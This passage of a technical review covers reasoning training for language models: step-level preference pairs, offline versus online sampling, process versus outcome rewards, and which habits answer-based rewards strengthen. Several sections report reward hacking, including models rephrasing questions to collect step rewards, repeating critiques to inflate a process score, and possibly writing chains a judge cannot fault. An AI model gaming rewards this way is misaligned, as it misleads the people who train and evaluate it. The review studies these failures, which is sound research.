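Step-level pairs have made a bigger difference in some experiments with long chains. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) split reasoning between two parts of a model. A small add-on writes a short description of the next step, and the main model carries it out. To build a pair, they sampled two candidates for the same step and used eight continuations of each to estimate its chance of leading to a correct answer. They kept the pair only if one estimate was at least about 1.5 times the other.

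They also trained ordinary single-level models with three other methods, using the same amount of data. All began by imitating chains from DeepSeek's R1. The table gives average accuracy across two mathematics tests, a science test and a logic test.

| Base model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Two-level with step pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
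| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |

Step-DPO beat whole-chain DPO by 5.8 to 7.5 points and came within about a point of GRPO. Whole-chain comparisons were especially imprecise here because chains could run to thousands of tokens and the first error could be almost anywhere. The two-level design also helped, but not by itself. The two-level Llama model averaged only 55.3 when trained on whole-chain pairs.

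Questions that require a search engine present another problem, because a model can retrieve the wrong document and still reach the right answer by chance. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a judge to decide whether each step was logically valid and whether the retrieved passages supported it. They used the judge to build a tree of alternative steps, paired better steps with worse ones, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the pairs with DPO. Across five question-answering benchmarks, the model gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1, which is trained by reinforcement learning from final answers.

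Kim and colleagues stress that they used 5,000 training questions, compared with about 170,000 for Search-R1. That comparison understates the data their method used, because a 32-billion-parameter model also labelled the steps of nearly 32,000 chains to train the judge. Their tests of individual components are more informative. The method scored 32.7% without the judge, using pairs based only on final answers, and 30.2% with imitation in place of DPO, so having pairs at all mattered more than having the judge.

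Another refinement is to grade the chains, because a right-or-wrong label treats a chain with one arithmetic slip the same as a thoroughly flawed one. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, prompted a model to solve each of 450 problems with eight different strategies, such as working backwards, and had a language model score the results from 0 to 1. They first trained on pairs that set the best strategy against each of the others, then on pairs that compared better and worse attempts at the same strategy. This stops a good strategy from being ranked lower merely because the model carried it out badly. Across seven models, the rate of choosing the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%, and accuracy on familiar kinds of mathematics problem rose by up to 6.6 points. However, the scoring model determined which strategy counted as best, so the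 rise in choosing it partly measures agreement with that model.

### Solving forwards and checking backwards

The same right and wrong chains can teach a model to check answers instead of producing them. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used DPO to train two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on material from 2,000 GSM8K problems. One copy learned to prefer correct solutions over wrong ones, while the other learned to prefer correct verdicts ("pass" or "fail") on a proposed answer over wrong verdicts. Each model then solved test problems and checked its own answers.

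| | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Correct answers it rejected | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Wrong answers it rejected | 67.8% | 44.7% | 46.3% |

Training the model to check answers barely affected how well it solved problems. More worryingly, both kinds of training made the model less likely to notice its own mistakes. This is partly because both trained models accepted more answers, so they rejected fewer correct answers but also caught fewer wrong ones. The percentages imply that the original model rejected 79 answers, 40 of them correctly (51%), while the model trained to check rejected only 28 but was right more often, with 19 rejected correctly (68%).

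The test used only 350 problems for the first two models and 250 for the third, so a 3.5-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The fall in detected errors is less likely to be chance, but it is based on only 40 to 60 wrong answers per model, and the mistakes that remain after training may be harder to spot.

### Fixed pairs or fresh samples?

Training is offline if it uses a fixed set of pairs, and online if the current model keeps producing new ones. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared the two directly by varying how often the chain-writing model was updated. On mathematics problems, online DPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin and GRPO slightly. Much of the advantage attributed to reinforcement learning may therefore come from fresh samples. Updating the chain-writing model only occasionally worked about as well as updating it continuously.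 The pattern was the same on open-ended tasks without checkable answers.

One reason, according to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), is that fixed pairs cover only the chains already collected. As training changes the model, it can start making mistakes that appear in none of them. However, using only chains from the current model lowered accuracy in the Gemma experiments. Xiong and colleagues reached 51.2% on MATH by taking 20 of every 30 chains from the current model and 10 from the previous one. When all 30 came from the current model, accuracy was 49.5%, apparently because the chains had become too alike.

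The main argument for offline training is that it uses fewer resources. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that it can produce competitive reasoning models, and that generating all the chains in advance uses hardware much more efficiently. The paper acknowledges that a model trained this way can't keep discovering more complex chains as it improves. For agents that browse the web, every new attempt requires more live searches. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoids these searches during preference training by sampling several attempts per task beforehand. It scores the attempts with a language model and pairs the best two with the worst two, which yielded about 21,000 pairs.

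Offline pairs are a reasonable choice when generating new attempts takes a lot of compute, or when a later stage will sample anyway, as with Olmo 3. When answers can be checked and there is enough compute to sample, the direct comparisons support generating new chains at least every few updates.

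## Is it better to reward each step or only the final answer?

Step-level preference pairs compare two versions of a single step, while reinforcement learning can score every step of a chain. These step scores are called process rewards, and a score for the final answer alone is called an outcome reward. In mathematics, outcome rewards have generally been enough to make answers more accurate. Process rewards have done more to keep the reasoning sound, and some have sped up training, but most depend on a step scorer that the model can learn to exploit.

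### One chain, two verdicts

A school hires 4 buses with 45 seats each for 168 pupils and 7 teachers. How many seats stay empty? The answer is 5, and this invented chain reaches it through two mistakes:

| What the model writes | Correct result | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 45 = 180 seats | 180 | | 1 |
| 168 + 7 = 165 people | 175 | | 0 |
| 180 − 165 = 5 empty seats | 15 | 1 | 0 |

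The mistake in the subtraction cancels the one in the addition, so the final answer is correct. With an outcome reward, GRPO would reinforce every token in the chain, including both mistakes. A process reward for correct steps would reinforce only the multiplication.

Even here, the developers have to decide what counts as a correct step. If the model had written 180 − 165 = 15, the subtraction would be correct but would use a wrong number from an earlier step. Some scorers would accept this step, while others would mark every step after the first mistake as wrong.

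### The founding experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter base model. The study measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step. Human raters checked the steps of 200 correct answers per model.

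For outcome feedback, the researchers used several rounds of rejection fine-tuning to train the model on its own correct chains. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate human-written solutions, which demonstrate good steps. They also trained a step scorer on human labels for 1,560 solutions. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer selected one.

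| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer check | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then RL with outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
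| Human solutions, then RL with step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final-answer error rates, but the model trained with the answer check made more mistakes on the way to correct answers. In one chain, it correctly calculated that a man who uses six face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace error rates are rough estimates because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

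The outcome scorer, a network trained to predict whether a solution's final answer would be correct, was surprisingly good at judging individual steps. Its judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. A learned outcome score can therefore provide information about steps that a plain answer check can't. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where bad steps may be more likely to produce a good result.

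Sound steps also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the system could skip the 30% of problems where its confidence was lowest, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the models trained to imitate human solutions and threefold for the model trained with the answer check.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected far more human labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). OpenAI's contractors marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The team trained a step scorer on these labels and multiplied its scores to estimate the probability that every step in a solution was correct. Ten steps scored at 0.98 each give a product of 0.82, but lowering one score to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.08.

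A fixed model derived from GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH test problems, and the step scorer picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step scorer picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two scorers had learned from different solutions, the team also trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, which the large step scorer labelled. The scorers trained on step labels still did better than those trained on outcome labels.

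In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to select solutions. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the scores. Training is a harder test of a scorer because the model changes. In a 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin explain that the model comes to produce text increasingly unlike the scorer's training data, so the scorer has to extrapolate.

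### Labelling steps without people

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an estimate of how useful each step is. They cut a solution off after the step, had a model finish it $N$ times, and counted how often it reached the known answer $a^*$:

$$\hat v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a^*]$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer from continuation $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This formula gives the soft label. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

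With eight continuations from each point, the bus problem might look like this:

| After the | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | |
| Addition | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.750 |
| Subtraction | 8 of 8 | 1.000 | 1 | +0.875 |

The soft label exposes the mistake in the addition, but the hard label misses it because one continuation happened to reach the right answer anyway. Neither label exposes the mistake in the subtraction, because that mistake restores the right answer. These labels measure whether a step leads to the correct answer, which is usually but not always a sign that the step is correct.

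Hard labels also pass more bad steps as $N$ grows. A bad step that leaves each continuation a 10% chance of success passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps and found that agreement was 86% at $N=4$ and fell as $N$ increased. With more continuations, soft labels came closer to the human judgements, but scorers trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

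Math-Shepherd then used a scorer trained on hard labels to give rewards at the end of each step in PPO. Mistral 7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome scorer reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so step rewards added about two points on each benchmark. For Llama 2 7B, step rewards gained 2.4 points over outcome rewards on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH.

The scorer seemed less useful once PPO had improved the model. Before PPO, picking Mistral's highest-scored solution out of 256 solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the majority vote did better, with 42.3% against 41.1%. These differences are small, but Wang and colleagues also concluded that the original scorer was not good enough to supervise the improved model.

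### Rewarding progress

A step's estimated value depends heavily on what came before it. Suppose a step in one partial solution lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, while a step in another raises it from 20% to 40%. Ranking the steps by value favours the harmful one. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues for rewarding the change in value instead, which is −0.05 for the harmful step and +0.20 for the helpful one.

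Rewarding progress also removes an incentive to pad the chain. Like the ideal credits described earlier, the changes in value add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start, so extra steps can't raise the total. Rewarding the value itself lets extra steps raise the total. For example, if the values come from a model strong enough to solve a problem 90% of the time, every restatement of the question earns another 0.9 without bringing the solution any closer. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on values from strong models, the trained models only rephrased the question.

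The choice of the model whose chance of success is measured, which they call the prover, matters a great deal. If it is the model under training, progress rewards push in the same average direction as an outcome reward. A separate prover can provide a different signal, but not if it is too weak to succeed from anywhere or strong enough to succeed from everywhere. One option is to give the model several tries and count a success if any try works. Suppose two possible steps leave the model with a 10% and a 30% chance on a single try:

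| Tries | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four tries make the difference clearer, while 32 nearly erase it.

Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning on MATH to train Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards to the outcome reward. Final accuracy was more than 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone. Earlier automatic step scorers had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. Training was also about six times as sample-efficient, not counting the continuations needed to train the progress scorer. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models.

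Progress rewards would still reinforce the faulty subtraction in the bus problem, with a reward of +0.875, because their goal is to help the model find correct answers. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. Their method is meant to produce more correct answers and doesn't guarantee sound derivations.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step scorers

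DeepSeek tried step scorers early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons in DeepSeek's report:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what a single step is.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model finds ways to score well without reasoning better.
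- The scorer needs retraining, which complicates the whole process.

These lessons come from one project's early stages, not a controlled comparison, and "inevitably" is stronger than the evidence supports. Setlur and colleagues found that training with a fixed scorer helped, though their models were much smaller and their runs shorter. But later work supports each of the first three concerns.

Even a formal proof checker doesn't settle what counts as a wrong step. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a system that translates written steps into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and uses the checker's verdicts as labels. In one case, a step correctly used the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but the system marked it wrong because the translation referred to the theorem in a form that the installed version of Lean's library didn't accept. The system also flags the first step that lacks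 a justification, even if the step is true, whereas ProcessBench, a test for step scorers, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

Steps written in ordinary prose are even harder to judge. Kim and colleagues trained a step judge for questions that require a search engine, and had a leading model review the judge's training labels. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. They attribute the low figure to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds useful information, but it is based on few examples, since reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the review. Even so, the judge slightly improved the results of their preference training.

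*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two problems with a process reward. The researchers trained a model to critique responses and then judge them, using a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. At first they measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points, but late in a longer run the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its outputs grew very long and its process reward rose, while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the system that compared critiques to check for repetition first.

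Learned reward models that score whole answers have the same weakness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run with a helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. Dropping step scores therefore removes only part of the risk, and R1-Zero avoided learned reward models altogether. Rewarding how a chain of reasoning looks can also make it less informative, because the model may learn to leave out whatever scores badly while still relying on it internally.

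Another option is to check steps with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step scorers bring back the weaknesses that answer checks had removed. It instead builds a solution from operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks that each step respects them. This needs no step labels and is harder to game. However, the program can only enforce what the declaration specifies. In the bus problem, 165 people would pass a check for whole numbers.

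### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from?

A single score for a long chain seems to contain much less information than a score for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the disadvantage is smaller than it looks. Their method starts from chains with only a total score $R$ and finds step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible:

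$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F}\sum_{\text{chains}}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$, $a_h$ is the step taken, and $\mathcal F$ is a set of candidate reward functions. Any algorithm designed for step rewards can then use $\hat r$.

What matters is whether $\hat r$ gives the right average reward for a new model that behaves differently from the one that produced the data. With $n$ scored chains and probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

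$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$C$ measures how far the new model departs from the data. It is the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, of how often the new model takes a step to how often the old one did. Earlier analyses suggested that with outcome feedback, the relevant ratio would be the one for whole chains, which can be much larger. If the new model makes each of 20 independent choices twice as often as the old one, the ratio is 2 for single steps but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for whole chains.

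The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The data cover the situations and steps that the new model will produce.
- The true reward function is among the candidates in $\mathcal F$.
- The total score is a sum of rewards for individual steps.

The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. The example with 20 choices works because many chains pass through the same situation. But Pan and colleagues define the situation as the entire text so far, so every different text is a new situation. The ratio for the last step then equals the ratio for the whole chain, which can be enormous. The same problem affects step rewards, so outcome feedback is still not much worse, but neither guarantee is very reassuring.

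The result also allows for "polynomial factors", which can matter in practice. In the formula above, doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many chains to get the same guarantee. The theorem is therefore consistent with the sixfold speed-up from progress rewards. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. They also prove that progress measured with any model is a valid process reward, whereas rewarding values can lead to worse behaviour. This fits the experiment in which models learned to rephrase the question.

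### Do answer checks favour sound chains?

Checking only the final answer gives full reward to a chain of reasoning in which two errors cancel out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such chains may be rare enough for training to favour sound reasoning anyway. This is a different team from the one that tested human evaluators.

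Suppose a share $p$ of the sampled chains are sound. A sound chain gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and an unsound one with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{unsound: }-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes sound chains more likely. This is the earlier rule about features that are more common in correct answers, with soundness as the feature. For example, if $p=0.2$, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, the average advantage is +1.31 for sound chains and −0.33 for unsound ones. But an unsound chain that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.78, the same as a sound one.

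To test this, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of reasoning several times. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if a sample had a correct answer and a chain that passed. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead by this measure even with 1,024 samples per problem. The base model caught up when only answers counted, which is a central result in the pass@k dispute. The trained model's advantage was smaller on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

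The judge is the weakest part of the evidence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to write chains in which this judge finds no errors. They also checked some chains by hand, but mostly for problems where the judge had rejected every chain even though some answers were right. This can show whether the judge was too strict, but not whether it accepted bad chains.

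They also tested the chains without relying only on the judge, by training fresh copies of the base model to imitate chains from different stages of RLVR. Later chains generally produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in them, and models trained on chains from the end of RLVR nearly matched the RLVR model's pass@1. RLVR evidently made the chains more useful for training, but it may not have made them sounder as the judge defined soundness.

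Checking only the final answer also leaves some unsound reasoning in place. After 400 training steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question the judge accepted only about 70% of the reasoning chains behind those correct answers. Once every answer in a group is correct, GRPO can't remove the remaining faults in the reasoning.

The theorem's main assumption, that sound chains succeed more often, is plausible for most mathematics but weaker where answers are easy to guess. If $\beta$ in the example above were 0.7 instead of 0.1, the average advantage of a sound chain would fall from 1.31 to 0.18. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on difficult science benchmarks, conjectures that RLVR may encourage models to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it. Under an answer check, guessing and verifying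 is always better than giving up, and when it succeeds it receives the same reward as a derivation. The paper proposes a controlled training experiment to test the conjecture.

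## Which reasoning strategies does rewarding correct answers reinforce?

Rewarding correct answers reinforces whatever is more common in correct reasoning chains than in wrong ones, which could be careful checking or a turn of phrase. Researchers have mostly seen it strengthen habits that the starting model already had, including some that don't improve the answer. Counting how often a habit appears can't show whether it helps, so researchers have to add or remove the habit and see whether accuracy changes.

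### R1-Zero and the word "wait"

R1-Zero is the best-known case because DeepSeek gave it so little guidance. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the team applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt asked only for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. A program rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags, with equal weight. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question.

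During training, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew steadily longer. Ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", together appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one chain, partway through solving $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation.

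Longer answers alone could raise these counts, because the ten words include "but" and "however", which appear more often in any text as it gets longer. At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The spike in "wait" came at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to it.

The released R1 is a worse guide to what the reward produces because, before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of reasoning chains that people and a language model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. The team says R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects this engineering.

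### Habits that came before the training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero was trained from. Even without that training, the model wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested did something similar.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Reflection could still help, since a model may reflect most on the problems it is least likely to solve.

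Liu and colleagues also found that some of the gains credited to reinforcement learning come from making up for a prompt that suits the base model poorly. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 7.9% with R1's prompt format. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% with either prompt. The measured gain was therefore about 7 points with the question alone and about 32 with R1's format.

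Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether a model's existing habits affect how much it gains from training. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They tracked four behaviours, shown here with invented examples:

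| Behaviour | Example in this puzzle |
|---|---|
| Verification | "30 + 3 + 4 = 37, which is too high" |
| Backtracking | "Adding won't get there, so I'll try multiplying" |
| Setting subgoals | "First I'll make a small number from 30 and 25" |
| Backward chaining | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8" |

Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same PPO training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen showed all four behaviours more often from the start, and its use of verification and backtracking grew as its accuracy rose, while Llama showed little of either throughout training.

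To test whether the habits were responsible, the researchers first trained Llama to imitate Countdown chains that contained them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning. Chains that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Empty chains, or chains of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones, left Llama at 30–35%, so length alone did not explain the gain. More pretraining on web pages selected for these habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

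In models that had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet these last two each persisted when backtracking was the only other habit the model had learned. Whether a habit lasts can therefore depend on which others the model has learned.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's starting habits affect how much it gains. It is weaker evidence about which habits matter, because every set of behavioural examples included backtracking. Backtracking may also be more useful in Countdown than in other tasks, because Countdown consists largely of trying combinations and rejecting them.

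Counting verification phrases can be misleading. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. The count would have fallen even though Qwen was still checking.

### Rewards that say nothing about correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewards that favoured wrong answers could also help. Spurious rewards like these often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

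This is puzzling, because random rewards are equally common for every kind of step, so their effects should cancel out over many groups. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, compares three explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but the limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08. Since probabilities cannot exceed 1, the upper limit never restricts that token. Random increases can therefore be larger for tokens that the model already favours. In Qwen2.5-Math, this would strengthen an existing tendency to reason in code.

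Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

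The third explanation is that a strong model can benefit even without memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that, as far as the researchers could tell, Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, although the model may still have memorised the test problems. The review reports that the researchers also saw gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping bias was too small to matter as a signal. Clipping made the model more confident, but the paper found that greater confidence alone was not enough to improve results.

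*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Still, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math was released. Memorisation therefore probably explains much of the MATH-500 result.

Rewarding correct answers may not fully explain which strategies training reinforces. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The paper suggests that this instruction was enough to make the model produce useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

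Rewarding correct answers can also make a model use an existing strategy less. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that it reduced how often the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code on logic puzzles, while random rewards did not significantly change this. Llama 3.1 8B almost never used code before or after training.

A rise in accuracy after RLVR therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the correctness of its answers. Useful controls include training with random rewards and repeating the experiment on a second family of models. The test should be newer than both model families.

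### Choosing a method and getting better at it

Nobody knows exactly which strategies a real model had available before training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the strategies and teaching them to a small model. They used arithmetic modulo 11, which wraps around after 10, so 10 + 10 = 9. They replaced the numbers with symbols to make the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic less useful.

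Some problems were direct, giving a starting number and asking for the result. Others were inverse, giving the result and asking for the starting number. Either kind can be solved forward or backward:

| Method | Direct: start at 7, add 3, add 10, multiply by 4 | Inverse: add 3, add 1, and the result is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 7 + 3 = 10; 10 + 10 = 9; 9 × 4 = 3 | $x+3+1=3$, so $x+4=3$ and $x=10$ |
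| Backward | Undo each step from an unknown result: $3x-10-3=7$, so $3x=9$ and $x=3$ | 3 − 1 = 2; 2 − 3 = 10 |

Working forward is easier on direct problems and working backward is easier on inverse ones. (In this arithmetic, multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 = 1.)

The researchers made three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One imitated forward solutions, one backward solutions, and one a random mixture of the two. All the examples had two to five steps, and on new problems of that length each version scored about 80%. GRPO with an answer check followed, on problems of either the same length or six to nine steps. The table gives pass@1 on the longer problems:

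| Methods taught | Problem type | After imitation | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Direct | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Inverse | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Direct | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Inverse | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Direct | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inverse | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

Overall, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model that could use both methods reached at least 95%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute this result to two mechanisms.

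The first is **selection**. After imitation, the model with two methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it used the forward method for direct problems and the backward method for inverse ones. Selection accounted for most of its gain and was not possible for the other two models, which did not have multiple methods to choose from.

The second is **improvement**, carrying out a known method more reliably. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on long inverse problems without changing its method. Improvement took longer than selection and required long training problems. After training on short problems, the model with both methods did well on long direct problems but scored only 32.2% on long inverse ones, because it still made mistakes when working backward through many steps.

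**Amplification**, where a strategy becomes more common, was a side effect of selection. When direct problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set, the forward method's share of solutions rose to match. The increase reflected the mix of problems, not a general advantage of working forward. R1-Zero's growing use of "wait" could have a similar cause if its training set contained many problems where rechecking helps.

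Selection isn't guaranteed even when a model has both methods. In additional tests at five times the usual learning rate, the model with both methods ended at 51–54% in three of four settings, about the same as the one-method models. The main result also comes from one small model with two separate methods, whereas a real model's habits overlap. No new strategy appeared during training in this setup.

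### Which tokens carry the gain

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the trained model with the base model token by token. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

They ran both models on the same growing text. At each position, they checked which token each model considered most likely. If the two agreed, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they disagreed, the program inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet the combination scored 18.4%. The share of the gain that it recovered was therefore

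$$\frac{18.44-10.00}{19.32-10.00}\approx 90.5\%$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. The method recovered between 86% and 107% on MATH-500 with this pair and two others, including a Llama model.

Although the trained model supplied only four per cent of the tokens, that was about 250 tokens in an average response of 6,217. Each of them also changed the text that the base model continued from, and the responses became nearly twice as long as those the base model wrote alone.

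The first borrowed word was always "Alright", which is how the trained model usually begins. Making the base model start with "Alright" alone raised its score to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain. But starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The opening probably helps, but the 35% figure is uncertain.

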